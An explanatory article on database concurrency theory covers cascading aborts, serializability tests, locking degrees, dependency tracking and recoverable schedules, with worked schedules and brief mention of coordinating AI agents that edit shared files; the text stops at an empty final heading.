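# Cascading aborts and recoverable schedules: undoing work that others have already read

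## Transactions, schedules and what a commit promises

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect completely or not at all. Banks, airlines and shops run many transactions at once on the same data, and any of them may fail halfway. The database system then aborts the failed transaction, repairing the data as if the transaction had never run. If another transaction has already read something the failed one wrote, it has used a value that the system now treats as never written. If the system aborts this reader too, it may also have to abort any transaction that read from the reader, and so on. Database researchers call this a cascading abort. In the 1970s and 1980s they worked out rules for the order of reads, writes and commits that either ensure the system can carry out a cascading abort or prevent one from arising. Schedules that obey the weakest of these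 rules are called recoverable. The same problem arises wherever people or programs build on unfinished work, including the changes that AI agents make to shared files and records.

### A transfer that stops halfway

The standard account is the 1987 textbook *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman. It models a database as a collection of named data items, each with a value. An item can be a field, a record or a whole disk page, and the theory is the same for all of them. Read(x) returns the value of item x, and Write(x, v) replaces it with v. A program begins a transaction with Start and ends it with Commit or Abort. Transactions affect one another only through the items they read and write, so any message between them must also be stored in the database as an item.

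The book's opening chapter, *The Problem*, uses a program that transfers money between accounts. The program reads the source account's balance and aborts if it is too low. Otherwise it writes the reduced balance, reads the destination account's balance, writes the increased balance, commits, and only then tells the user that the transfer is complete. Suppose each account holds $200 and the transfer is for $100. After the debit, the accounts hold $100 and $200, and the $100 being transferred is in neither. If the machine crashes then and loses the program's working memory, the program cannot resume. On restart, the system has to abort the transfer and restore the source account's balance to $200.

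Gray (1980), in *A Transaction Model*, describes the same gap between a transfer's two writes as a temporary breach of the constraint that "money is preserved". A transaction may break such a constraint as long as it restores it by the end. A transfer can be left half finished even if the central machine does not crash. Lampson and Sturgis, in *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System*, point out that the two accounts may be on different machines, one of which fails, or that the client may crash between sending the two writes.

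In Gray's model, the system records an undo action in a log before it carries out each action. To abort a transaction, it applies the logged undo actions in reverse order. It needs the log because a write destroys the old value when the database keeps only one version of each item. According to a blog post named after the textbook *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*, the book's early chapters assume a single version, whereas later designs often keep several. A program can abort its own transaction, as the transfer does when funds are short. The system can also impose an abort after a crash or to break a deadlock (two transactions each waiting for the other).

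### What commit promises, and to whom

The system can abort a transaction at any time before it commits. By executing the commit, the system guarantees that it will not abort the transaction and that the transaction's effects will survive later failures.

*The Problem* illustrates this with a cash machine. A customer depositing money wants to be certain that the deposit will stand before walking away. When a customer withdraws money, the bank needs the assurance, so the machine should not release any notes until the withdrawal can no longer abort. If it pays out early and the withdrawal then aborts, the customer has the cash and the account returns to its old balance. The promise is therefore made to whoever is about to act on the result, which may be a person, an institution or another program.

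Gray's model separates things the system can change back from what Gray calls real entities, such as a $100 bill that a cash machine has dispensed. The system keeps a list of actions on real entities and defers them until the transaction commits. At commit, it saves the list to storage that survives a crash, then carries out the actions. If a crash interrupts this step, the system works through the list again on restart. It may have no record of whether the last action went through, so every action must be safe to repeat. One way to ensure this is to number messages so that the receiver can discard duplicates.

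No system can guarantee that committed data will survive every possible disaster. At a minimum, *The Problem* requires it to survive a failure that wipes main memory but leaves the disks intact. The chapter also requires read-only transactions to commit. For example, a printed total of balances is provisional until the transaction that computed it commits, and a user who relies on it earlier does so at their own risk.

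### Writing a schedule down

A schedule is the order in which the operations of several transactions are executed (Bernstein and colleagues write "history"). The textbook's second chapter, *Serializability Theory*, has a compact notation for it. T1 and T2 are transactions. w1[x] means that T1 writes item x, r2[x] that T2 reads x, c1 that T1 commits and a2 that T2 aborts. Time runs from left to right. Here is a short schedule:

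w1[x] r2[x] w2[y] c2 a1

Let x be the balance of an account, initially $200, and y a credit limit that the bank sets at half the balance. T1 deposits $5,000, so x becomes $5,200. T2 reads x, sets y to $2,600 and commits. Then T1 aborts, perhaps because the deposited cheque bounced, and x goes back to $200.

The notation deliberately omits these amounts. The scheduler, the part of the system that decides the order of operations, receives requests to read and write but not the computation in between. Bernstein and colleagues therefore assume that whatever a transaction writes may depend on everything it has read up to then. The schedule shows only that y might depend on the $5,200, so the system has to act as if it does.

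### Serializability and the graph test

Transactions can spoil each other's work even when nothing fails. Take the $100 transfer again, now as T1, with x and y as the two accounts, and let T2 be a program that prints the sum of the balances:

r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] r2[y] r1[y] w1[y] c1 c2

T2 reads $100 in x and $200 in y and prints $300, although the accounts hold a total of $400 both before and after the transfer. *The Problem* gives an example with a larger error. Two customers deposit $100 and $100,000 into an account holding $1,000 at about the same time. Both transactions read the balance as $1,000. The larger deposit writes $101,000 and commits, then the smaller one writes $1,100 and commits. The $100,000 deposit is lost, even though each program is correct when it runs alone.

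Running transactions one after another, in a serial schedule, prevents them from interfering with each other but wastes computing capacity. Serializability allows their operations to interleave as long as the result is the same as that of some serial schedule. That schedule can be in any order, so a customer who needs a deposit to take effect before a transfer has to wait for the deposit to commit before submitting the transfer.

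Serializability can be tested mechanically. Two operations of different transactions conflict if they touch the same item and at least one of them is a write. Only the order of conflicting operations can change the result, so swapping two reads is harmless. The test uses a graph with a node for each committed transaction and an arrow from Ti to Tj whenever an operation of Ti comes before a conflicting operation of Tj. The schedule is serializable exactly when the graph has no cycle.

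In the schedule that prints $300, w1[x] comes before r2[x], which gives an arrow from T1 to T2, and r2[y] comes before w1[y], which gives an arrow back. That is a cycle, and no serial order fits. Now let T2 read y later:

r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] r1[y] w1[y] c1 r2[y] c2

Both conflicts point from T1 to T2, and T2 prints $100 plus $300, just as if the whole transfer had come first.

The proof is short. If there is no cycle, one can list the transactions so that every arrow points forward. Running them serially in that order leaves every conflicting pair in its original order, and so leaves the result unchanged. If there is a cycle, any equivalent serial order would have to place some transaction before itself. (Strictly, this is a test for *conflict* serializability. *Serializability Theory* also describes a looser version, which admits some schedules whose graphs have cycles, but an efficient scheduler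 that allowed exactly those schedules could exist only if P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.)

The graph includes only committed transactions for two reasons. First, an unfinished transaction may have left the data half-changed, as when a transfer has debited one account but not yet credited the other, so it makes little sense to compare its result with a serial run of whole transactions. Second, the system can still abort any transaction that has not committed. A crash may come at any point, and the database should then reflect exactly the transactions that had committed by then. A sensible standard of correctness therefore has to hold at every point where a crash could occur. Serializability does, because removing nodes and arrows from a graph without cycles cannot create a cycle.

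This restriction leaves a hole, though. Go back to the credit limit:

w1[x] r2[x] w2[y] c2 a1

The test excludes T1 because it aborted, leaving r2[x] w2[y] c2. A single transaction produces no arrows and therefore no cycle, so the schedule passes. Yet the customer has a committed credit limit of $2,600 on a balance of $200. The test dropped the write that T2 had read, and the notation includes no values that would reveal the mismatch. Serializability does not determine what the system should do with T2 once T1 aborts. Even the corrected printing schedule is vulnerable, because T2 reads x before T1 has committed. The total is right only because T1 later commits.

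### Locks

Schedulers commonly enforce serializability with locks. A transaction takes a share lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it. Several transactions may hold share locks on the same item at once, but an exclusive lock excludes all other locks, and a transaction that requests a conflicting lock must wait. Locking each item only while updating it does not guarantee serializability, as an example in the lecture notes *CMPT 454* shows. Items A and B both start at 25; T1 adds 100 to each and T2 doubles each. T1 updates and unlocks A, T2 then updates both items, and T1 finishes with B. A ends at 250 and B at 150, whereas either serial order would leave them equal. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues gave the remedy in *The notions of consistency and predicate locks in a database system* (1976), which is that a transaction may not request a new lock once it has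 released one. Each transaction therefore acquires locks in one phase and releases them in a second, so the rule is called two-phase locking. The rule still allows a transaction to release locks before it commits. In *Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency in a Shared Data Base*, Gray, Lorie and colleagues (1976) warned that a transaction which unlocks an item it has changed can no longer be undone without "cascading backup" to any later readers, and noted that transactions usually keep their locks to the end for that reason.

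### Where the theory came from

O'Neil's *Concurrency Control Chapter* dates the need for concurrency control to the early 1960s, with the Sabre airline reservation system and an application at the Weyerhaeuser company, and puts the first papers explaining it more than ten years later. By June 1975 an IBM report by Gray, Lorie and Putzolu (1975), *Granularity of Locks in a Large Shared Data Base*, had defined a transaction as a series of accesses that takes a database from one consistent state to another. It also noted briefly that unless updates are hidden until a transaction completes, "transaction backup might cascade to other transactions".

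The 1976 paper addressed this concern by letting a transaction choose one of four degrees of consistency, each adding a rule to the degree before. It calls a value dirty as long as its writer can still undo it. It applies "commit" to single writes, so a write is committed when the transaction gives up the right to undo it.

| Degree | Rule added | Locks that enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do not overwrite other transactions' dirty data | Exclusive lock for each write, possibly brief |
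| 1 | Commit no write before the end of the transaction | Exclusive locks held to the end |
| 2 | Do not read other transactions' dirty data | As degree 1, plus a share lock for each read, possibly brief |
| 3 | No other transaction dirties data this one has read until it completes | As degree 2, with share locks also held to the end |

The paper's example is an industrial control system. A program that logs gauge readings can run at degree 0, committing each reading at once. A program that computes the mean and variance of the readings needs degree 1, so that if it stops after writing only one of them, the system can undo that write. A display that shows the mean should run at degree 2, because it must not show a figure that the system later withdraws. Anything that reads both figures needs degree 3, or it might pair the mean from one run with the variance from another.

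Gray and colleagues found that if every transaction runs at degree 1 or higher, recovery from a crash loses no update of a completed transaction. But there may be no schedule that would have produced the recovered state, because some completed transactions may have read the output of transactions that recovery has undone. This cannot happen at degree 2. A commentary on the paper, *Granularity of Locks and Degree of Consistency in a Shared Data Base* (2016), equates degree 1 with the setting that databases now offer as Read Uncommitted and degree 2 with Read Committed, but cautions that the match with the official SQL levels is complicated.

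The degrees mix two questions, how transactions interfere with one another and what survives an abort. Vassos Hadzilacos treated the second question separately in a 1983 conference paper and a 1988 journal version. The abstract of the journal version, *A theory of reliability in database systems*, states that serializability is "not adequate in the presence of common failures" and proposes further conditions, including recoverability. *Serializability Theory* credits Hadzilacos with defining the three conditions that the textbook places alongside serializability: recoverable, cascadeless and strict. A scheduler has to enforce these conditions separately from serializability, because a schedule can pass the graph test and fail all three, as the credit-limit schedule does.

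## Why aborting one transaction forces others to abort

In the credit-limit schedule, T2 had already committed when T1 aborted, so the $2,600 limit stayed in place on a balance of $200. If T2 had still been open, the system could have undone both the limit and the deposit. *The Problem* explains that a transaction can have two kinds of effect: the values it wrote, and its influence on any transaction that read them. An abort has to remove both, so the system has to restore the old values and abort the transactions that read the new ones.

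### Who has read from whom

Several transactions may write the same item before someone reads it, so the theory needs an exact rule for whose value the reader got. In the textbook's definition, T2 reads x from T1 if three conditions hold:

1. T2 reads x after T1 has written it.
2. T1 has not aborted before T2 reads x.
3. Any other transaction that wrote x between T1's write and T2's read aborted before the read.

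The source of a read is therefore the transaction that made the latest write to that item not yet undone at the time of the read. T2 "reads from" T1 if T1 is the source of at least one of T2's reads.

The second condition excludes transactions that read the data after the system has undone the aborted transaction's writes. In an example from UNSW's database course slides, *Properties of Schedules* (2021), T1 writes x and aborts, and T2 reads x, writes it and commits. If T1 is rolled back before T2 reads x, T2 gets the old value and there is no problem. If the rollback comes between T2's read and write, or after T2 commits, T2 has used a value that no longer exists.

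The textbook's smallest cascade has two transactions and two items, x and y, both initially 1. With the written values added to the notation, it runs:

w1[x, 2] r2[x] w2[y, 3] a1

T1 might change x from 1 to 2, after which T2 reads x, adds one, and stores the result, 3, in y. If T1 then aborts, the system restores x to 1. Without T1, T2 would have read 1 and stored 2 in y, so the system also aborts T2 and restores y to its original value of 1.

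A cascade can also reach transactions that share no data items with the one that failed. In an example from UNSW, T3 writes x, T2 reads x and writes y, and T1 reads y and writes z. If T3 aborts, T2 must also abort, and then so must T1, even though T1 never used x.

A larger example shows which transactions escape. Every item starts at 10, and no transaction has committed when T1 aborts:

r4[x] w1[x, 20] w2[z, 11] r3[z] r2[x] w2[y, 21] w3[v, 12] w5[x, 30] r6[x] w6[u, 31] a1

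| Transaction | What it read | Source of the value | When T1 aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | x = 20 | T1 | Aborts |
| T3 | z = 11 | T2 | Aborts |
| T4 | x = 10 | Initial value | Survives |
| T5 | Nothing | None | Survives |
| T6 | x = 30 | T5 | Survives |

T4 read x before T1 changed it. T6 read x after T1's write, but T5 had already overwritten T1's value. If T5 had aborted just before T6's read, T6 would have read T1's value, 20, and would have had to abort when T1 did.

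T3 must also abort, even though no information from T1 could have reached it, because it read z before T2 had read anything T1 wrote. Aborting T2 removes all of T2's writes, including the 11 in z, which would leave T3 with a value that no remaining transaction wrote. An abort can therefore spread to transactions that the bad data never reached. Once the system has finished, x is 30, u is 31, and y, z and v are back at 10.

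### The search for dependents

To find every transaction that has to abort, draw an arrow from each transaction to each one that read from it. Then:

1. Mark the transaction that is aborting.
2. Mark every transaction that read from a marked one, and repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
3. Abort all the marked transactions and undo their writes.

In the example, the arrows run from T1 to T2, from T2 to T3 and from T5 to T6, so a search from T1 marks T2 and T3 and then stops. The marks also keep the search from looping when two open transactions have read from each other. *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a pair, in which T1 reads T2's uncommitted write on one record while T2 reads T1's on another.

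Undoing a write requires care when several transactions have written the same item. Restoring x to its value before T1's write would erase the 30 that T5 wrote. Strict schedules avoid this problem.

The search marks enough transactions. Deleting all their operations from the schedule leaves every remaining read with the same source. That source was either an initial value or a write by an unmarked transaction, since otherwise the search would have marked the reader. Any write between the source and the read belonged to a transaction that had already aborted. The value read is also unchanged, because the writer computed it from its own earlier reads, to which the same argument applies. The surviving transactions therefore did exactly what they would have done without the marked ones. Marking fewer would leave some surviving transaction with a value it read from a deleted one.

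To cascade an abort, a system needs a record of which transactions read from which, and systems differ in how precisely they keep it. Guo and colleagues' own locking protocol, Bamboo, lets transactions read uncommitted data and, for each item, keeps an ordered list of the transactions that have finished updating it. When a transaction that wrote the item aborts, every transaction behind it in the order aborts too. If the transactions in the example had queued for x in the order of the schedule, this rule would also have aborted T5 and T6, which read nothing from T1.

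*Cooperative Update Exchange in the Youtopia System* (2009) compares methods that track dependencies with different levels of precision. The crudest keeps no record of reads and, when update number *i* aborts, aborts every update with a higher number. A method called COARSE assumes that a query depends on every earlier update that wrote to any table the query used. A third method takes more computation and comes close to finding only the true dependencies. All three are safe, because treating too many transactions as dependents only wastes work, whereas missing one leaves a bad result in place. Precision also depends on the choice of data item. If an item is a whole disk page, a transaction that reads one record on the page is treated as having read from whichever transaction last changed any other record there.

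A system can also do the searching in advance. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a model in which each transaction records, as it reads, every transaction it depends on, directly or through others. When one aborts, a single pass over these sets finds every dependent, because the sets contain only writers that have already finished. With writers that are still open, the sets can go out of date. In the six-transaction example, T3 would have recorded only T2, since T2 had not yet read from T1, so a single pass for T1 would have missed T3.

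### Four premises

The argument for cascading aborts rests on four premises:

1. An abort must leave no effect.
2. The effects of a transaction include those on transactions that read its writes.
3. The system cannot see how a program used a value, so it treats every read as dependence.
4. No reader has committed.

The first three conditions give the system a reason to abort the readers. The fourth lets it do so without revoking a commit, and a system can ensure the fourth holds by delaying the readers' commits.

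For an aborted transaction to have "no effect," the system must remove the values it wrote but need not undo the delays it caused. Suppose T3 is waiting for a lock that T1 holds. During the wait, T4 changes y and commits. Then T1 aborts, and T3 gets the lock and reads the new y. If T1 had never run, T3 would have read the old y. The system still does not abort T3, because T3's result is the same as if T4 had run first, and serializability accepts any serial order.

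Nor does every contact with an aborted transaction's data count as an effect on the other transaction. Take a blind overwrite, a write by a transaction that has not read the item:

w1[x, 2] w2[x, 3] a1

*The Problem* points out that there is no cascade here, because T2 would have written 3 whatever x was before. x therefore stays at 3.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether a write is blind. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that coordinates AI agents working on the same files or machines, treats a write as blind if repeating it leaves the same result. Setting a configuration key to a given value twice has the same result as setting it once, so that write is blind. Adding an entry to a list twice leaves two entries, so that write is not blind even if the program never reads the list, because the result depends on what the list already contained.

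### Reads that made no difference

The assumption that every read creates a dependence is the most open to challenge. T2 might read x, ignore the value and write a constant. If the transaction that wrote x then aborts, aborting T2 as well achieves nothing, because T2 would write the same constant when rerun. *Serializability Theory* still treats T2's write as dependent on its read, because the scheduler has no information about what T2 computes between them.

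Even someone who could inspect the program might find it hard to be sure that a value had no influence. For example, a program may read a balance only to check that it is not negative. Nothing it writes later contains the balance or anything calculated from it, but the check decided whether the program continued.

A program that could judge whether a changed read affects its work might not have to abort, and Lyu and colleagues rely on language models to make this judgment. Agents read broadly before they act. If one agent scans a log file and another then adds a line to it, the first agent's plan usually stays the same. CoAgent notifies an agent when someone has changed a value it read, and the agent decides which of its actions, if any, need correcting. These experiments involve overwrites rather than aborts, but in both cases the agent has to decide whether its work is still valid without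 the old value.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks chosen to collide, running each pair ten times with an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. In 5 of the 100 runs, an agent received the notice and misjudged whether it mattered. That rate is low for one pair of agents, but a long cascade would require many such judgements. With ten readers and independent errors at 5% each, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. The proof that CoAgent's results are serializable also assumes that the agents judge correctly. Treating every read as dependence avoids this assumption but wastes work.

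Sometimes the value a transaction reads does matter, but the abort doesn't change it. Suppose x is 1, T1 writes 1 again, perhaps because someone saved a form without editing it, and T2 then reads x. If T1 aborts, the definition still requires T2 to abort, although T2 would have read the same value without T1's write. The notation doesn't include values, so the theory can't distinguish this case from one in which T1 changed x.

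A system that stores values could compare them and avoid aborting T2 if everything T2 read from aborted transactions passes the comparison, including details such as a version number or a time of last change if the program looked at them. Some parallel simulators use a similar technique called lazy cancellation. When a process has to roll back, it reruns first and cancels only the earlier messages that the rerun fails to reproduce, so a process that received a correct message may never have to roll back.

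### Rerunning the reader

In the textbook cascade, the right value of x is available once T1 has aborted. The system could run T2's program again with x equal to 1, which would put 2 in y. Rerunning it is sensible but does not avoid the abort, because the system still has to remove the 3 from y and deal with any transactions that read it. If the rerun produces the same output, the transactions that read that output could in principle avoid being aborted, by the same reasoning as for the unchanged form.

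Rerunning a transaction can also require new input from the user. *The Problem* considers a transaction that shows a user some output and then asks for input. The second run may read different data and show different output, and the user might then want to give a different answer, so the system cannot reuse the old answers.

A less wasteful approach is to rerun only part of the transaction. *Repairing Conflicts among MVCC Transactions* (2016) describes MV3C, a method for repairing transactions that have read obsolete data. MV3C keeps a graph of each transaction's reads and attaches to each read the code that depends on it. When a check finds that some reads are no longer valid, the system gives the transaction a new starting time and re-executes only the code attached to those reads. *Transaction Repair* (2014) goes further and connects transactions in a circuit. Each transaction reports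 which data it is sensitive to, and later transactions in the serial order adjust their output when they receive corrections from earlier ones.

In the six-transaction example, partial repair could keep T3 from having to abort. T2 wrote z before it read x, so the system would keep that write and redo only T2's later operations. The value T3 read from T2 would then still be valid.

These methods work because the system has a record of which computations depend on which reads, which the third premise assumes it lacks. CoAgent's agents have to reconstruct that record from their own histories. In one test, an agent set up a trial copy of a service using a faulty software image (the packaged program that the service runs), just before another agent repaired the original. When the first agent learned of the repair, it changed only the image in its copy. The correction was complete 6.4 seconds after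 the repair, compared with about 29 seconds when the system aborted the agent and it started over.

### Operations that return nothing

One can also remove dependence by telling the system more about the operations themselves. Suppose x counts the visitors to a museum and two transactions each add one to it. Written as reads and writes, the second transaction reads the first one's total and depends on it:

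r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] w2[x] a1

*Serializability Theory* shows how to add an operation Increment(x), which adds 1 to x and returns no value. If x starts at 5 and transactions T1 and T2 both increment it, x becomes 7. If T1 then aborts, the system subtracts 1, leaving 6. T2 can continue because it never read x, so it could not have depended on T1's increment. The system must undo T1 by subtracting, because restoring the old value of 5 would also erase T2's increment.

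Two increments commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the final value or anything they return. An increment and a decrement also commute. A read does not commute with an increment, because the value it returns depends on which came first, so a transaction that reads the count is again at risk of a cascading abort.

Preventing cascades alone does not require operations to commute. In *Semantics-Based Concurrency Control*, Badrinath and Ramamritham rely on a weaker property they call recoverability, a term they apply to a pair of operations and not to a schedule. An operation is recoverable with respect to an earlier one if it returns the same result whether or not the earlier one took place.

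When two transactions each push an item onto a shared stack, the pushes do not commute, because their order decides which item ends up on top. But a push returns only an acknowledgement, so the second transaction gets the same reply with or without the first push. The system can therefore run the second push immediately and record a commit dependency, so that if both transactions commit, they do so in the order of their pushes. If the first transaction aborts, the system removes its item from beneath the second one, and the second transaction can still commit.

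One operation can be recoverable with respect to another without the reverse being true. Suppose a withdrawal succeeds only if the account has enough money. If it follows an uncommitted deposit, its success may depend on that deposit, so the withdrawal is not recoverable with respect to the deposit. A deposit that follows an uncommitted withdrawal is recoverable with respect to it, because the bank accepts the deposit whether or not the withdrawal is undone.

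Badrinath and Ramamritham simulated a database that used this property and found that transactions finished sooner. The gain persisted when processors and disks were limited, but it was larger when transactions competed less for them. This is plausible, since a transaction that no longer has to wait for another to commit may still have to wait for a processor. To use the method, someone has to work out in advance, for every pair of operations, whether one can affect the other's result.

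### How large a cascade can get

A rough model, not taken from the literature, estimates how the number of dependents grows with time. Suppose each open transaction, including each dependent, gains new dependents at an average rate r, and none closes before the first transaction does. The average number of affected transactions N, counting the first, then grows at the rate rN. After a time D, N is e^(rD), so there are e^(rD) − 1 dependents on average.

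| rD | Average number of dependents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 19 |

If each transaction, including each dependent, gains a new dependent every five minutes on average, one that stays open for five minutes will have about 1.7 dependents that must abort if it does. One that stays open for fifteen minutes will have about 19, eleven times as many.

The number of dependents also varies widely around the average. If reads occur at random, a transaction with rD equal to 3 has a 5% chance of having no dependents and a 12% chance of having more than 40. Early readers tend to add the most dependents because they have the most time to acquire readers of their own.

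The model is unrealistic in several ways, most of which make it overestimate the size of a cascade. It doesn't account for the fact that transactions that only read can join a cascade but never extend it, or that a transaction has to write something before others can read from it. It also counts a transaction twice if it reads from two affected ones. Most importantly, the number of open transactions is limited. If there are only 20 and new reads fall evenly on affected and unaffected ones, the average for rD equal to 3 drops from 19 to fewer than ten. But Guo and colleagues found that when many transactions compete for the same data, the number that have to abort together can be as large as the number running.

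Using a single rate r for all transactions is another simplification. Guo and colleagues use an approximation from earlier work on locking, in which a transaction's probability of meeting a conflict is about NK²/2M when N transactions run at once, each requests K locks, and the requests are spread evenly over M items. For 32 transactions with 16 requests each on 100 million items, that is about one in 24,000, so hardly any transactions would read another's uncommitted data. Large cascades need a few items that nearly every transaction uses, such as a running total. The assumption that no dependent transaction finishes early is more realistic than it looks, at least in systems that make readers wait to commit until the transactions they read from have committed.

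A cascade also needs an abort to start it. *Atomic RMI 2* (2016) describes a system for sharing objects between machines in which conflicting transactions wait, so only a programmer's explicit abort can start a cascade. The paper describes these cascades as infrequent because another transaction must already have used an object that the aborting one released early. Bamboo also aborts transactions to prevent deadlocks, so a cascade can start without a programmer requesting an abort.

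Aborted transactions usually start again, which adds to the load and means later cascades can abort more transactions. Lubachevsky, Shwartz and Weiss (1991), in *An Analysis of Rollback-Based Simulation*, studied this kind of feedback in a general model of parallel processes that run ahead and sometimes have to roll back. They identified three ways rollback can become excessive and found that a system may pass abruptly from stable to unstable. A method that is efficient on a small system can become inefficient on a large one, and a system can run quickly for a while and then suddenly slow down. They also designed a tunable method, Filtered Rollback, and proved that it stays efficient under certain assumptions. Their model concerns simulation, so its thresholds do not carry over to databases, but their findings mean that a few uneventful months on a small system are weak evidence of how a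 larger one will behave.

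## Recoverable schedules: when it is safe to commit

A cascading abort can remove every effect of a failed transaction only if all the transactions that read from it are still open. In the credit-limit schedule, T2 is already closed when the abort comes:

w1[x] r2[x] w2[y] c2 a1

*The Problem* describes the system's two options, both wrong. If the system leaves T2 alone, the committed limit is based on a deposit that officially never happened, because with T1 aborted, T2 should have read a balance of $200, not $5,200. If the system aborts T2 and restores the old limit, it breaks the guarantee it gave by executing c2, and the customer may already have borrowed against the new limit.

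A better recovery method would not help, because the mistake was committing T2 at c2, before T1 had finished. T1 could still have aborted for any reason, including a crash, so the system made T2's changes permanent when it might still need to undo them. If it had delayed T2's commit until T1 finished, it could have aborted both without undoing a committed transaction.

### The exact condition

A schedule is recoverable if transactions commit only after every other transaction they read from has committed. In symbols, if T2 reads from T1 and c2 is in the schedule, then c1 comes before c2 in the schedule.

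The condition restricts only commits. Open transactions may read any uncommitted value they like. It also applies whether or not anything goes wrong later, so the credit-limit schedule is already unrecoverable at c2, before T1 aborts. Weikum and Vossen (2002), in *Transactional Information Systems*, go through all eight ways in which two transactions can end after T2 has read x from T1. They use a broader test, but for these eight cases it gives the same answers as recoverability:

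| Ending after w1[x] r2[x] | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| c1 c2 | Yes | T2 commits after its source |
| c1 a2 | Yes | T2 never commits |
| a2 c1 | Yes | T2 never commits |
| a2 a1 | Yes | T2 never commits |
| a1 a2 | Yes | T2 never commits |
| a1 c2 | No | T2's source has aborted |
| c2 a1 | No | T2 committed too early |
| c2 c1 | No | T2 committed too early, though T1 happened to succeed |

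The condition mentions only direct reads, but it also applies along chains of reads. Suppose T3 read from T2, T2 read from T1, and T3 has committed. Then T2 must have committed before T3, and T1 before T2. So if T1 can still abort, no transaction that depends on it, directly or through others, has committed, and all of them can still be aborted too.

A weaker condition would not be enough. If a transaction commits while another transaction it has read from is still active, a crash immediately afterward forces the system to undo the writes it read, even though its own commit cannot be undone.

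### Holding the commit

To enforce recoverability, a system has to separate a program's request to commit from the commit itself. Between the two, the transaction has finished its work but the system can still abort it. The system also needs to record what each transaction is waiting for. It can do this with commit dependencies, each of which prevents one transaction from committing before another has committed.

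Larson, Blanas and colleagues (2012), in *High-Performance Concurrency Control Mechanisms for Main-Memory Databases*, describe the bookkeeping. Each transaction has a counter of its unresolved dependencies, a list of the transactions that depend on it, and a flag that tells it to abort. When T2 reads an uncommitted value from T1:

1. T2 adds one to its own counter and enters its name on T1's list.
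2. If T1 commits, it subtracts one from the counter of every transaction on its list.
3. If T1 aborts, it sets the abort flag of every transaction on its list, and each of those does the same for its own dependents.
4. T2 can commit once its counter is at zero, provided nobody has set its flag.

T2 waits only at the end of its work, and only if T1 has not finished by then. In this design, a transaction can read only from one that has completed its own processing and is preparing to commit, which keeps the period of uncertainty short.

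*Optimistic Deadlock Handling with Redo Log-Based Speculative Versioning under High Contention* (Yoo, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that its system, RCC, produces only recoverable schedules. In RCC, a transaction can see another's uncommitted value only through one kind of read. Every such read creates a commit dependency, and the commit procedure honours every dependency, so no read can make a schedule unrecoverable.

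The proof is easy because the system catches every relevant read, but some are easy to miss, such as a read that finds nothing. Suppose T1 deletes an account, and T2 skips it while adding up all balances. If T1 aborts, the account still exists and T2's total is too low. Larson and colleagues therefore give a transaction a commit dependency when it skips a record because of another transaction's uncommitted change, just as they do when it reads such a change.

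A write can also hide a read. Jepsen's *G1a (Aborted Read)*, a reference page from a group that tests databases, defines an aborted read as a committed transaction reading a value written by an aborted one. Suppose T1 writes x and aborts, T2 commits a new value of x computed from T1's value, and T3 reads the result. If the system logged T2's operation as a plain write, no transaction has formally read from T1, although T1's value has reached both T2 and T3. One remedy is to also count a write as a read if it transforms the existing value. T2 then has a commit dependency on T1, which aborted, so T2 cannot commit.

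Some conflicts don't require a transaction to wait. If T2 reads u and T3 then overwrites it, T3 can commit first, because it read nothing that T2 wrote and T2's abort would not affect it. Weikum and Vossen describe a scheduler that makes a transaction wait if it has overwritten an uncommitted value without reading it. Recoverability doesn't require this, but waiting makes the earlier write easier to undo.

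### The cascade that remains

Holding back commits does not prevent cascading aborts. Take the same schedule with T2 still open:

w1[x] r2[x] w2[y] a1

This schedule is recoverable, but it would stop being so if T2 committed, because T1 will never commit. T2 must therefore abort. Recoverability permits cascading aborts, and in a case like this it requires one.

T2 must abort once a1 occurs, even if its program has an hour of work left. The sooner the system aborts T2, the less work T2 wastes and the fewer transactions can read from it. During a cascade, RCC makes any transaction that needs an affected record wait until the cascade ends, so that no new transactions join the cascade.

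### A transaction that only reads

*Non-Monotonic Snapshot Isolation* (2013) requires any transaction, even a read-only one, to abort if it has seen the effects of an uncommitted transaction that later aborts. A read-only transaction has no writes to undo, but its result can still be wrong, as when a printed total of balances includes a deposit that later aborts. When the read-only transaction aborts, the user knows that the result is invalid and must be computed again.

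The same advice holds in a database that never shows uncommitted values. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a program that requests Read Uncommitted gets Read Committed instead. Yet according to *Transaction Isolation*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, programs running at the Serializable level should not treat what they read as valid until the reading transaction has committed, even if it is read-only. Before then, the system may abort the transaction because the values it read, although all committed, fit no serial order.

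The one exception is a read-only transaction that its programmer has marked as deferrable. It waits at the start until the system can give it a view of the data that is certain to be free of such problems. It can then trust each value as soon as it reads it, instead of having to wait until the end of the transaction.

### Two transactions that read from each other

Suppose T1 writes x, T2 writes y, and each then reads what the other wrote:

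w1[x] w2[y] r1[y] r2[x]

T1 and T2 must each wait for the other to commit first, so both wait forever. This deadlock is worse than one caused by locks. When two transactions each wait for a lock the other holds, the system can abort one and let the other continue. Here, aborting T1 forces T2 to abort too, because T2 has read data that T1 wrote, so both lose their work.

Committing T1 and T2 together in a single indivisible step would remove the danger that one might abort after the other had committed, but it would not make the result correct. Each transaction read the other's write, so each should come before the other in any serial order, which is impossible. *Generalized Isolation Level Definitions* (2016) lists this pattern as a separate anomaly, "circular information flow".

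A system can prevent such cycles. Larson and colleagues give each transaction a number when it finishes its normal processing, and a transaction waits only for those with lower numbers. A cycle would need at least one transaction to wait for a higher number, so none can form.

RCC lets cycles form and looks for them in the background. If every transaction in a cycle has used another's uncommitted write, RCC aborts them all. Some cycles can be broken with fewer aborts. Suppose T2 has read from T1, T3 from T2 and T4 from T3, and T1 then overwrites a record that T4 had read earlier. No serial order fits, so at least one of the four must be aborted. Aborting T1 would force the other three to abort too, but no transaction has read from T4, so RCC aborts T4 and keeps the rest.

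### The last member of a long chain

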